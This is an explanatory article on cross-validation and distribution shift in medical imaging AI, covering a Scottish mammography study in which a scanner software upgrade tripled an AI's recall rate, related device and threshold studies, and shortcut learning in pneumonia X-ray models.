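# Cross-validation, unforeseen distribution shifts and the cost of retraining

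## Cross-validation and distribution shift: what the terms mean

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will do on data outside its training set. The developer splits one dataset into parts, trains the model on all but one of them, measures its error on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) traces sample splitting to work by Larson in 1931 and the general method to papers by Stone and Geisser in the mid-1970s. Medical imaging studies often rely mainly on cross-validation for evidence. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2026 review of classifiers for the disease, found that about half of the studies used k-fold cross-validation and only 4% tested on a completely separate dataset.

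A distribution shift is any difference between the data the developer had and the data the model receives in use. A hospital can cause one overnight by updating the software on its mammography machines. The developer can plan to detect such changes and retrain the model, or can try to build a model that needs no retraining, but both approaches have drawbacks.

### Five folds and a hundred images

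Suppose a developer has one mammogram from each of 100 women, each labeled "cancer" or "no cancer" based on a biopsy or later follow-up. Five-fold cross-validation then works as follows.

1. Shuffle the images and deal them into five folds of 20.
2. Set fold 1 aside, train a model on the other 80 images, run it on the 20 in fold 1 and count the mistakes.
3. Do the same with each of the other folds set aside, starting the training from scratch every time.
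4. Add up the mistakes. If the five models make 3, 5, 2, 4 and 4 of them, that is 18 in 100, and the cross-validated error is 18%.

Every image serves exactly once as held-out data, which the developer keeps out of training and uses only for measurement. The developer then usually trains a final model on all 100 images and releases it with the 18% figure.

To state what the 18% estimates, write P for the source distribution: the population and process that produced the developer's data, down to the machines and the radiologists. Let X be an image, Y its label and f a trained model. A loss function puts a number on each prediction, in the simplest case 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The expected error of f under P is

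R_P(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

With the 0-or-1 loss, R_P(f) is the share of mistakes the model would make over an unlimited supply of new images from the same source. Q is the deployment distribution, meaning the population and process behind the images the model receives in use, and R_Q(f) is the same expectation with Q in place of P. The hospital cares about R_Q, but cross-validation estimates R_P. Every fold comes from P, so the estimate does not account for shifts that the developer did not foresee.

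Even without distribution shift, the 18% estimate tends to be slightly too high. Lei shows that the estimate is unbiased for the average error of models trained on 80 images, but the released model is trained on 100, and more data usually reduces error.

### The i.i.d. assumption, and what the method does well under it

The theory assumes the data are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. "Identically distributed" means that every example, including future ones, comes from the same P. "Independent" means that, once P is known, one example gives no further information about another.

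Independence fails easily in imaging, where one patient often contributes several pictures. If one view of a breast is in the training folds and another view of the same breast is in the held-out fold, the model can use features specific to that woman, and the measured error will be too low. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Evaluate Performance of a Classifier* examined this problem using small patches cut from 333 tissue cores from 231 prostate patients. It ran cross-validation by leaving out patches, then cores, then whole patients. Only leaving out whole patients guarantees that no patient appears on both sides of the split. Assigning patients rather than images to folds is therefore a simple fix. The "identically distributed" half of the assumption has no such fix, because it is partly a claim about future data.

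When both halves hold, cross-validation is good at detecting overfitting, where a model fits accidents of its training data. A model that only memorised its training images would make no mistakes on them but would do no better than guessing on the held-out fold. Cross-validation also compares models fairly, since all of them are tested on the same images and chance differences in the difficulty of those images partly cancel. However, Lei notes that it is hard to tell the best model from one that overfits slightly using standard k-fold cross-validation. If a developer tries many variants and keeps the one with the best score, that score will also be too optimistic.

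Cross-validation is most useful when data are scarce. A single test set of 20 images would leave the other 80 unused for measurement, whereas the folds use all 100 for both training and testing. The result is still imprecise. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) found with brain scans and simulations that at around 100 samples, the cross-validated accuracy commonly misses the true accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points either way. Even an ideal test, equivalent to 100 tosses of a biased coin, has a margin of about 7 points. On his figures, the true error behind the 18% could be 10% or 26% even if the procedure was carried out correctly. He nonetheless called cross-validation the best tool available, because the alternatives rely on assumptions about the form of the data.

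### The model in hand and the average model

The 18% could describe the error of the released model, which was trained on these particular 100 images, or the average error of the same training procedure over many possible datasets drawn from P, each with 100 images. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani showed in *Cross-validation* (2021) that, at least for linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average better than it estimates the error of the released model.

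Their proof concerns ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a straight-line relationship, with normally distributed noise and squared-error loss. The fitted model's true error depends on the data only through the estimated coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the observed and fitted values. A classical result shows that the coefficients and residuals are statistically independent once the inputs are fixed, so the estimate doesn't indicate whether this training set happened to yield a lucky or an unlucky fit. Bates and colleagues point out that cross-validating on a second dataset with the same inputs but fresh noise would give an equally good estimate of the first model's error.

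It is unclear how far this applies to imaging, because neural networks for images are very different from least squares. In simulations with logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, there was a small correlation between the estimate and the error of the specific model. A weak correlation also appeared with regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple). The distinction also fades as the dataset grows if the number of parameters stays fixed.

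The paper's second finding is a more practical concern. Developers often attach a confidence interval to the cross-validated error as though the 100 individual errors were independent, but they aren't, because each image is also used to train the models tested on the other folds. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The paper proposes a nested version of cross-validation that corrects most of this problem but requires about 1,000 times more model fits.

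Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, also start from the point that cross-validation evaluates a modelling strategy, while the user receives one model. They blend the result from one held-out set with the cross-validation results from other splits. In a test on hourly bicycle rentals, with 80 training records, the blend reduced the average estimation error by 6%, from about 2,050 to 1,925 (in squared rentals). All of these refinements make the estimate of error under P more accurate.

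### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of images and labels factors in two ways: P(X, Y) = P(X)P(Y|X) = P(Y)P(X|Y). The common kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs. In its textbook form, the distribution of images, P(X), changes while the chance of disease given the image, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives this definition and lists scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as causes. For example, a model trained on brain scans from mostly old patients might then receive scans of younger people.

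Acquisition shift is distribution shift caused by differences in how images are taken or processed. *RadEdit* (2023) lists a scanner's manufacturer, hardware and software among its sources, along with the imaging protocol. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of a model trained on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner and then used on images from conventional 1.5-tesla ones. Software can vary even among one manufacturer's machines. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a collection of about 40,000 mammography studies in which Hologic machines ran at least nine software versions. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) surveyed such differences between machines in the United Kingdom because AI software may work less well on images taken with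 settings unlike those used for its training images.

Acquisition shift does not always fit the textbook definition of covariate shift, because it can also change P(Y|X). For example, if new software brightens every image, a speck of a brightness that used to indicate a calcium deposit may now be ordinary tissue. Castro and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a third variable, the patient's actual anatomy. They define acquisition shift as a change in how anatomy turns into an image, and distinguish it from a change in the population.

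A **change in prevalence** is a change in P(Y), the proportion of patients who have the disease, while P(X|Y), the way sick and healthy patients look on the image, stays the same. For example, a chest X-ray model may be trained on a collection in which half of the patients have pneumonia and then used in a clinic where one in twenty does.

Annotation shift, as Castro and colleagues call it, is a change in how people assign labels. The images don't change, but the same image would now receive a different label. Their examples are health centres that use slightly different grading scales, or that employ trainees where others employ senior radiologists. They see no clear general solution short of recalibrating the labels or annotating some of the data again.

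Different kinds of shift often occur together. In the 3-tesla example, the research patients were also older than the clinic's, so the population changed along with the scanner. The kinds are also easy to confuse. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis* that a change in image characteristics can move a model's scores in much the same way as a change in disease prevalence, although the two need different fixes.

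A domain is one identifiable source of data, such as a hospital, a scanner model or a software version. An unforeseen shift is a shift of any kind that the developer had no data on and did not think to test for.

### Scores, thresholds and the AUC

An imaging model usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the decision threshold, the score at which a result counts as positive. For example, a clinic might screen 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer, and call back every woman who scores 50 or more. If a software update on the mammography machine then raised every score by 5 points, women who would have scored between 45 and 50 would also be called back. If there were 100 such women, one of whom had cancer, the clinic would call back 99 more women without cancer to find one more with it.

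| Measure | Definition | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | share of women with cancer who score at or above the threshold | 8 of 10 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Specificity | share of women without cancer who score below it | 891 of 990 (90%) | 792 of 990 (80%) |
| Recall rate | share of all women whom the clinic calls back | 107 of 1,000 (10.7%) | 207 of 1,000 (20.7%) |
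| AUC | share of pairs, one woman with cancer and one without, in which the woman with cancer scores higher | 9,009 of 9,900 (0.91) | 9,009 of 9,900 (0.91) |

The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. Pan and colleagues write it as a count over such pairs. Adding 5 to both scores in a pair doesn't change which is higher, so the AUC stays at 0.91. But every woman whose old score was within 5 points below the threshold is now recalled, and the clinic's workload nearly doubles. A uniform fall in scores would instead lead to missed cancers, which take longer to notice than a crowded recall clinic.

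Prevalence affects only some of these measures. If 100 of the 1,000 women had cancer, and sick and healthy women looked as they did before the update, the expected sensitivity, specificity and AUC would stay the same. The recall rate would rise to 17%, and 80 of the 170 women called back would have cancer, compared with 8 of 107 before.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* applied an AI score to 2,257 screening examinations from 2011 to 2013, all of which human readers had recalled. One threshold would have prevented 30.1% of the false-positive recalls but lowered sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%. Published sensitivities also depend on which cancers a study counts. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* includes cancers that surfaced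 after the screening visit, over 39 months of follow-up, and reports a sensitivity of 54.1% for Google's mammography system and 43.7% for the first human reader.

The AUC needs a fair number of diseased cases before it becomes stable. In *Classification performance bias between training and test sets*, Hou, Lo and colleagues (2023) used the mammograms of 700 women with an early form of breast cancer, 114 of whom were found at surgery to have invasive disease. They repeatedly split the cases into 400 for training and 300 for testing. For one type of model, the test AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 depending only on the split. Cross-validation over all the cases reduced this variation, but the typical AUC stopped changing only beyond 500 cases, and using all the cases this way left none for an independent test.

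In the clinic with the software update, a new threshold of 55 would restore all the old decisions. Adjusting the threshold or the scores without changing the model's weights is called recalibration. It works perfectly here because the update raised every score by the same amount. If the update had raised the scores of healthy women more than those of women with cancer, some pairs would have changed order, the AUC would have fallen, and no single threshold could have restored all the old decisions.

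## What happened when medical imaging equipment changed

Between 2016 and 2019, the breast screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, upgraded the software on four of its five mammography machines. When researchers later ran a commercial AI model on the stored images, it flagged about three times as many women in images taken after the upgrades as in those taken before.

### The Scottish screening study

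The study appeared in 2023 and covers 55,916 screening visits by women aged roughly 50 to 70. All five machines were the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Two human readers examined each woman's images, and a third settled disagreements. The readers recalled 5.0% of the women and found 450 cancers.

The AI was version 2.0.1 of Mia, made by the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies. It turns the four standard views into a score between 0 and 1, and Kheiron had preset the threshold for recall at 0.1117. Kheiron's staff ran Mia retrospectively, so it affected nobody's care, and they had no access to the outcomes. Academic researchers calculated its performance in a workspace the company could not access.

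At the preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 26,671 women, or 47.7% of those screened. That would have caught 438 of the 450 cancers, but the UK standard for recall is below 9%, and no service could do follow-up examinations on half the women it screens.

Kheiron therefore used a set of labelled screens from the service to choose a threshold for Grampian, 0.2938. At this threshold, the monthly recall rate jumped on four of the machines, at different times. The image headers, which are technical records stored with each image, showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% under version 1.7 and from 23.8% to 38.6% under version 1.8, although nobody had updated Mia in the meantime.

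The first human reader's monthly rate changed little, from 3.8–6.9% before the upgrades to 2.5–7.9% after them, and the readers' sensitivity and specificity rose slightly. These results make it unlikely that the women had changed. The timing also makes it unlikely, because a change in the population would probably not have coincided with each machine's upgrade.

The study reports only that the upgrade included several enhancements that might affect the images. Mackenzie and colleagues say it changed the images' sharpness in a way hardly visible to the human eye. Their account differs from the original study in identifying the new software as version 1.10 and in describing the increase in recalls as fourfold.

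### Two separate problems with the threshold

The preset threshold was already far too low before any machine received the upgrade. Only 10,256 of the 55,916 screens came from upgraded machines. Even if Mia had recalled all of those, it would still have recalled 16,415 (36%) of the other 45,660. The likely cause is the machine model, because Kheiron had calibrated Mia on a range of equipment, including an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

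The software upgrade was a second problem. No single threshold suited both versions, so Kheiron chose 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images from after it. Together, these thresholds brought the study's recall rate down to 13.0%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, incorrectly reports that the rate fell to 13.0% first and then tripled after the upgrade.

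Mia's AUC over the whole dataset was 0.95, which looks excellent. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so the first problem could not lower it.

The second problem is that the upgrade changed only some women's scores. Suppose it raised the scores of everyone imaged under version 1.8. This could lower the AUC only through pairs where the woman with cancer was imaged under the old software and the healthy woman under the new, which make up about 16% of the total. In another 12%, the versions are reversed, so the higher scores help. In the remaining 72%, both women were imaged under the same version. The AUC pooled across all these pairs can therefore stay high while the recall rate triples. For the same reason, the AUC of 0.95 doesn't show whether the upgrade also made Mia worse at ranking women within version 1.8.

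### What the repair required

Kheiron received 16,204 labelled screens to set the first local threshold. They included images from 200 women with confirmed cancer, 4,000 women whose next screen three years later was also clear, and 8,000 women presumed healthy without that confirmation. Splitting the data by software version then left too few cancers from after the upgrade, so the researchers supplied 35 more. At Grampian's rate of about 8 cancers per 1,000 screens, a service would need to screen about 4,300 women to find 35 cancers.

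The researchers tested the result on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used for calibration.

| Reader | Women recalled | Cancers found, of 303 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 52.1% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 | 87.6% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 95.2% |

The new thresholds would have spared about 16,000 women a recall but missed 21 cancers that the preset threshold would have caught. Mia would still have found more cancers than the first human reader, and it would also have flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds. But its 13.0% recall rate is well above the national standard, and the researchers concluded that Mia would work best alongside human readers.

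They also doubted that many centres could gather enough data to repeat the exercise, or had the expertise. Time is a further obstacle. A confirmed healthy label takes three years, and in 14 years of records from one medical physics department, Mackenzie and colleagues found Hologic software versions that appeared for only a year or two. A service that waited for full follow-up could finish labelling after the version had gone. (A method called unsupervised prediction alignment avoids the need for labels by matching the distribution of new scores to the old one.)

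These results come from one product at one centre with a mostly White population. The evidence that the upgrade caused the jump is strong, but it might have had a smaller or larger effect on a different AI.

### Mammography studies since then

In its next study, the Scottish group used a newer version of Mia live at the same service in 2023, as an additional reader for 10,889 women (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Because of the earlier result, the service paused all hardware and software changes to its mammography machines while the study ran.

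Kheiron had recommended recalibrating before the study started, but time and governance constraints ruled that out, so the team used thresholds derived from the older data. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% before. De Vries and colleagues suggest that ordinary variation or a change in machine software between the two studies may have caused the increase. The extra reading still led to the diagnosis of 11 cancers in women whom the usual readers had not recalled. Freezing the machines is a reasonable precaution for a study of about seven months, but it is harder to imagine as a permanent policy because manufacturers also use updates to improve the images.

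Google's mammography system had trouble with the same Hologic model. In the retrospective part of *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the system recalled 6.3% of 77,840 women imaged on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of 4,692 women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions. Older machines can easily dominate a training set. In the mammography collection that *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes, more than half of the studies came from the Lorad Selenia and only 2.5% came from a Selenia Dimensions running version 1.8.

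Google then ran its system silently at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, with thresholds based on images from around 2016. After two weeks, the AI's recall rates at the two screening services were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. New thresholds reduced the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so this was again a threshold problem that the AUC did not reveal. The equipment was only part of the cause. The researchers also point to human readers who had become more specific over the years and to differences in the mix of cases, so the Scottish upgrade is cleaner evidence for the effect of equipment alone.

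### What an update can alter

Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 mammography machines across the UK, recorded between January 2023 and February 2024. There were seven machine models, with between two and seven software versions in use on each. Hologic's release notes for these versions list changes to how the software displays implants and the edge of the breast. One version also raised the X-ray dose for small breasts. Siemens machines of the same model also differed in dose, with settings from 80% to 150% of the standard. If a hospital discovers that an update has disrupted the AI, it may be unable to reverse the update.

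X-ray dose seems to affect AI performance more than radiologists' performance. In *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025), William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and his team studied seven acquisition parameters, including machine version, X-ray exposure and compression force. They tested the 11 best models from an earlier public competition, and an ensemble that combines their outputs, on 28,278 mammograms taken between 2010 and 2019. The parameters were associated with differences of up to 10 percentage points in sensitivity and 5 in specificity for both AI and radiologists.

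However, the AI ensemble and the radiologists reacted to different changes. Each increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a 4.5-point fall in the ensemble's specificity and no detectable change in the radiologists'. More compression lowered the radiologists' specificity by 1.3 points and had no detectable effect on the ensemble's. A hospital therefore can't assume that the AI still performs well after an update just because its radiologists do.

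These are associations in routine data. Lotter's team adjusted for several clinical factors, but the exposure a woman receives depends partly on her anatomy. Only 324 of the examinations led to a cancer diagnosis within a year, so the sensitivity figures are rough. Still, a change in dose is one plausible way an update could cause false alarms from the AI without affecting human readers.

### When the scores fall

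In Scotland and London the AI recalled too many women, which staff would notice within weeks. Data from a Swiss screening programme show the more dangerous error, scores that are too low. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from three machine models. The median score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 10 on Siemens images, 8 on GE images and 3 on Philips images. For cancers that the programme had found, the medians were 75, 74 and 28 respectively.

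The best single threshold across all the images was 23. On the Philips machines, it flagged 5.0% of women and caught 23 of 35 cancers, whereas human readers had caught 33. The best thresholds for the individual machines were 16 for Philips, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens. Using them cut the share of women flagged across the programme from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised the number of cancers caught on Philips machines to 27. That was still six fewer than the human readers had caught, and lowering the threshold further would have flagged more healthy women.

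Each of the three machines imaged different women, but the gap of about 10 points in the average score remained after adjustment for age, breast density and other factors. Blum and colleagues suspect that the developer had trained the model on too few Philips images. If so, the remedy is more training, as it was for a retinal-scan system whose developers moved it to a second type of scanner. However, the Philips figures are based on only 35 cancers, and the researchers chose and tested their thresholds on the same data, which makes the device-specific thresholds look better than they are.

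The size of the error from reusing a threshold on another manufacturer's images also depends on the AI system. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) set thresholds for three AI systems on Swedish images from either GE or Philips machines, then applied them to images from the other manufacturer. With thresholds from GE images, false positives on Philips images were 63% too high for one system and more than 430% too high for the other two. With thresholds from Philips images, the systems found between 13% and 33% fewer cancers on GE images than they should have.

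The direction of the error also varies. All three systems in Sweden needed a higher threshold for Philips images than for GE images, while ProFound AI in Switzerland needed a lower one. The two studies used different rules to choose their thresholds, but a hospital still can't apply a correction worked out for one AI to another.

### An ultrasound update that helped some models and harmed another

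Shear wave elastography is an ultrasound technique that measures the stiffness of a lump by timing a wave as it passes through the tissue. The wave travels faster in stiff tissue, and cancers tend to be stiff. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (Cai, Golatta and colleagues, 2025) examined how a change in the software that calculates this speed affected diagnostic models.

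They developed four models by tenfold cross-validation on 1,288 patients, all measured with the original software. The AUCs in development were 0.88 to 0.94. They then tested the models on 385 patients from another centre, where a physician had measured each lump with both the original and the updated software. This design is better than comparing two hospitals because both tests use the same patients and lumps. The update raised the average measured speed from about 3.0 to 4.9 metres per second.

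| Model | AUC, original software | AUC, updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a penalty for complexity | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS, which fits a curve from straight segments | 0.894 | 0.847 |

The fourth model, a support vector machine, gave probabilities that did not match how often patients had cancer, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

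Two models improved and one got worse, and the development scores did not predict the size or direction of these changes. The improvements are less surprising because the manufacturer had widened the range of measurable speeds to better separate benign from malignant lumps, and some models could use the better measurements without having trained on them. Cai and colleagues suggest that logistic regression coped because it is simple and XGBoost because it handles complicated data well. These explanations are in tension, and the study didn't test either.

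The old threshold may no longer work, even with a higher AUC. The measured speed, among the most important inputs to every model, rose by about 60%, so a clinic would need to check how the scores had changed.

The study was retrospective and used machines from one manufacturer. The models took only a handful of numbers as input, so the results may not apply to neural networks that process whole images. The decline in the MARS model was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The development patients had three real measurements each, while the test patients had two, and the researchers used the average of those two as the third.

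### Changing scanners in CT, MRI and X-ray

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, compared scanner changes across several kinds of imaging. They divided each of seven public datasets into two groups by scanner manufacturer. They trained a neural network on one group and tested it on held-out patients from both, then repeated the process, training on the other group. They ran each of the resulting fourteen settings ten times with different random seeds.

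The AUC was lower on the unfamiliar scanners in eleven of the fourteen comparisons. The average fall was 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues attribute this pattern to differences in how standardised each type of imaging is. An MRI operator can change several timing settings that alter the contrast between tissues, whereas CT settings vary less between machines.

The small effect in CT is fairly convincing because it holds across four datasets, but the ranking of MRI and X-ray is not convincing. A prostate model trained on Siemens images fell from 0.791 to 0.505, about chance level, and this one result dominates the MRI average. Without it, the average fall would be 0.034, smaller than the one for X-ray. The X-ray figure comes from one chest dataset, where the model lost 0.018 in one direction and 0.116 in the other. Different scanners may also serve different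 patients, so differences in population could explain some of the losses. The elastography study avoided this problem by measuring the same people twice.

Guo and colleagues also tested how much training on images from the new scanners would help. For the prostate MRI dataset and two of the CT datasets, they replaced part of the training set with images from the other scanner group, in steps from 10% to 50%, and tested the models on that group. In CT the added images made little difference, as expected, since performance had dropped little to begin with. In MRI they helped noticeably in one direction between the scanner groups but hardly at all in the other.

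The paper contradicts itself on which direction of transfer was easier. In its account of the mixing experiment, Siemens-trained prostate models transferred well and needed no help, but in the main results the same models fell to 0.505. In both parts, transfer was much easier in one direction than the other. A developer who tested only the easy direction would overestimate how well the models transfer.

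The researchers reported new-scanner images as a share of the training set, not as the number of scans a hospital would need to collect. When they ran short of these images, they filled the quota with duplicates, so a nominal 50% could contain less new information. They also tried adding random noise to the training images, which requires no new scans, to make the network rely less on fine detail. This lowered performance on both familiar and unfamiliar scanners.

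## Why no split of the developer's data can show the effect of an unforeseen shift

Before the Scottish study, Kheiron had never evaluated Mia on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, so more careful cross-validation of the images it had would not have revealed how a software upgrade on that machine would affect the recall rate. This limit is logical rather than technical, so it applies to any model and any way of dividing the data.

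### One score, two possible errors

The argument runs as follows.

1. The cross-validation score is a function of the developer's data, all of which come from P.
2. Take two possible deployment distributions, Q1 and Q2, that are both compatible with those data. Under Q1, the clinic's images look as they always have. Under Q2, a software update has changed them.
3. The score is the same in both cases, because it was fixed before either distribution produced an image.
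4. The model's true error can still differ. Suppose it is 10% under Q1 and 50% under Q2.
5. Any single estimate therefore misses by at least 20 percentage points in one of the two cases. An estimate of 10% is exactly right under Q1 and 40 points too low under Q2. An estimate of 30% is 20 points off in both, and nobody can guarantee a smaller miss than that.

In general, for any estimate e,

max(|e − R_Q1(f)|, |e − R_Q2(f)|) ≥ ½ |R_Q1(f) − R_Q2(f)|.

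Using 20 folds instead of five, or repeating the procedure with new shuffles, only changes how the developer processes the same data. Collecting more data from P adds information only about P. Even a developer who knew P perfectly would face the same choice between Q1 and Q2, because P does not determine Q. The i.i.d. assumption removes the problem by stipulating that Q equals P, which is false under an unforeseen shift.

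### A mark on the images of sick patients

A model can be right 90% of the time on images it has never seen and then fail because of a minor change. Suppose a hospital X-rays most of its sickest patients on a scanner that prints a small mark in the corner of the image. The developer has images of 50 sick and 50 healthy patients. The mark appears on 45 of the sick patients' images and 5 of the healthy patients'. A lesion is visible in 45 of the sick patients' images, and a harmless shadow that looks just like a lesion is visible in 5 of the healthy patients'.

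One model uses only the lesion, and another uses only the mark. If each of the five folds contains 10 sick and 10 healthy patients, with the exceptions spread evenly across folds, both models make two mistakes per fold and score 90% on each.

Then a software update removes the mark. The lesion model's error stays at 10%. The mark model now classifies everybody as healthy, so it is wrong about every sick patient and its error rises to 50%. For the mark model, these are the Q1 and Q2 of the argument above. If the hospital instead moved the marking scanner to a clinic for healthy people, reversing the pattern, the mark model's error would be 90%.

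The fold scores give no reason to prefer the lesion model. Training only reduces error on data from P, so it doesn't favour that model either. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They found that such models behaved differently under stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. In some cases, the training runs differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the network's starting weights.

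Cross-validation can also select the wrong model. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have used information that was not in the photograph. If so, the ink could improve predictions beyond what the lesion alone allowed, and the model with the best possible score under P would have to use it. But a clinic that wants a diagnosis before a doctor has judged the lesion won't have the ink.

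Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that held-out accuracy cannot select the best model for shifted data without further assumptions. They note that these assumptions depend on the task. A model that identifies birds should rely on shape rather than background or texture, but colour and texture can be the right features for recognising traffic signs or outlining structures in medical images. If several features predict the label "bird" equally well, more labelled photographs will not show which of them the user considers relevant.

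*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applied the idea to comparisons between medical imaging models. If two runs of the same model can differ significantly because of the seed, a difference between single runs of two models is weak evidence that one method is better. The paper adds the variation between seeds to an existing calculation of how often claims of superiority are false.

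### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Something similar to the scanner mark appeared in real chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They tested the networks on held-out patients from those hospitals and on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. They used one fixed split by patient instead of cross-validation, but it has the same limit because the held-out patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients.

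| Trained on | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled held-out data and 0.815 in Indiana. The pooled figure is also much higher than the network's AUC at either hospital alone, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. At those rates, in nearly three quarters of all pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A network can rank such a pair correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gives an AUC of 0.861.

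A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%). One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the corner would not have made the hospital unrecognisable, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

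To test whether the pneumonia networks relied on this, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with 5% pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the held-out AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. A developer choosing between the two networks on held-out data would have picked the one that did worse in Indiana.

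The evidence that the shortcut harmed performance in Indiana is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals ranked patients within Indiana about as well as within Mount Sinai, so most of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 seems to come from losing the easy pairs, not from any new difficulty with the Indiana images. The hospitals also used different labelling methods, and Mount Sinai's counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility. The pooled held-out AUC was still a poor guide to how well the network could detect pneumonia at any one hospital.

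Developing a model for a single hospital doesn't avoid the issue. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken in inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white inverted. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients (41.1% versus 32.8%), so knowing which machine took an image helped predict the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted images only when they looked through the data by hand. If the hospital had later bought the same machines for both departments, the machine would no longer have helped predict pneumonia, and cross-validation within Mount Sinai could not have measured the effect.

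### Reweighting the mistakes

So far the developer has had nothing but data from P. Suppose the clinic now supplies images from after the change, but without labels. Reweighting, or importance weighting, uses these to correct the estimate. It gives more weight to mistakes on the kinds of image that are common in deployment and less to mistakes on the kinds that are rare:

R_Q(f) = E_P[w(X) loss(f(X), Y)], with w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

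Here p(x) and q(x) are the densities of an image x under P and Q. Suppose 80% of the developer's brain scans come from old patients and 20% from young ones, and a model is wrong on 5% of the old patients' scans and 30% of the young patients'. Its error under P is 10%. If the deployment clinic has the opposite mix, each old patient's scan gets a weight of 0.25 and each young patient's scan a weight of 4. The weighted error is 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 30% = 25%, which is the model's error at that clinic.

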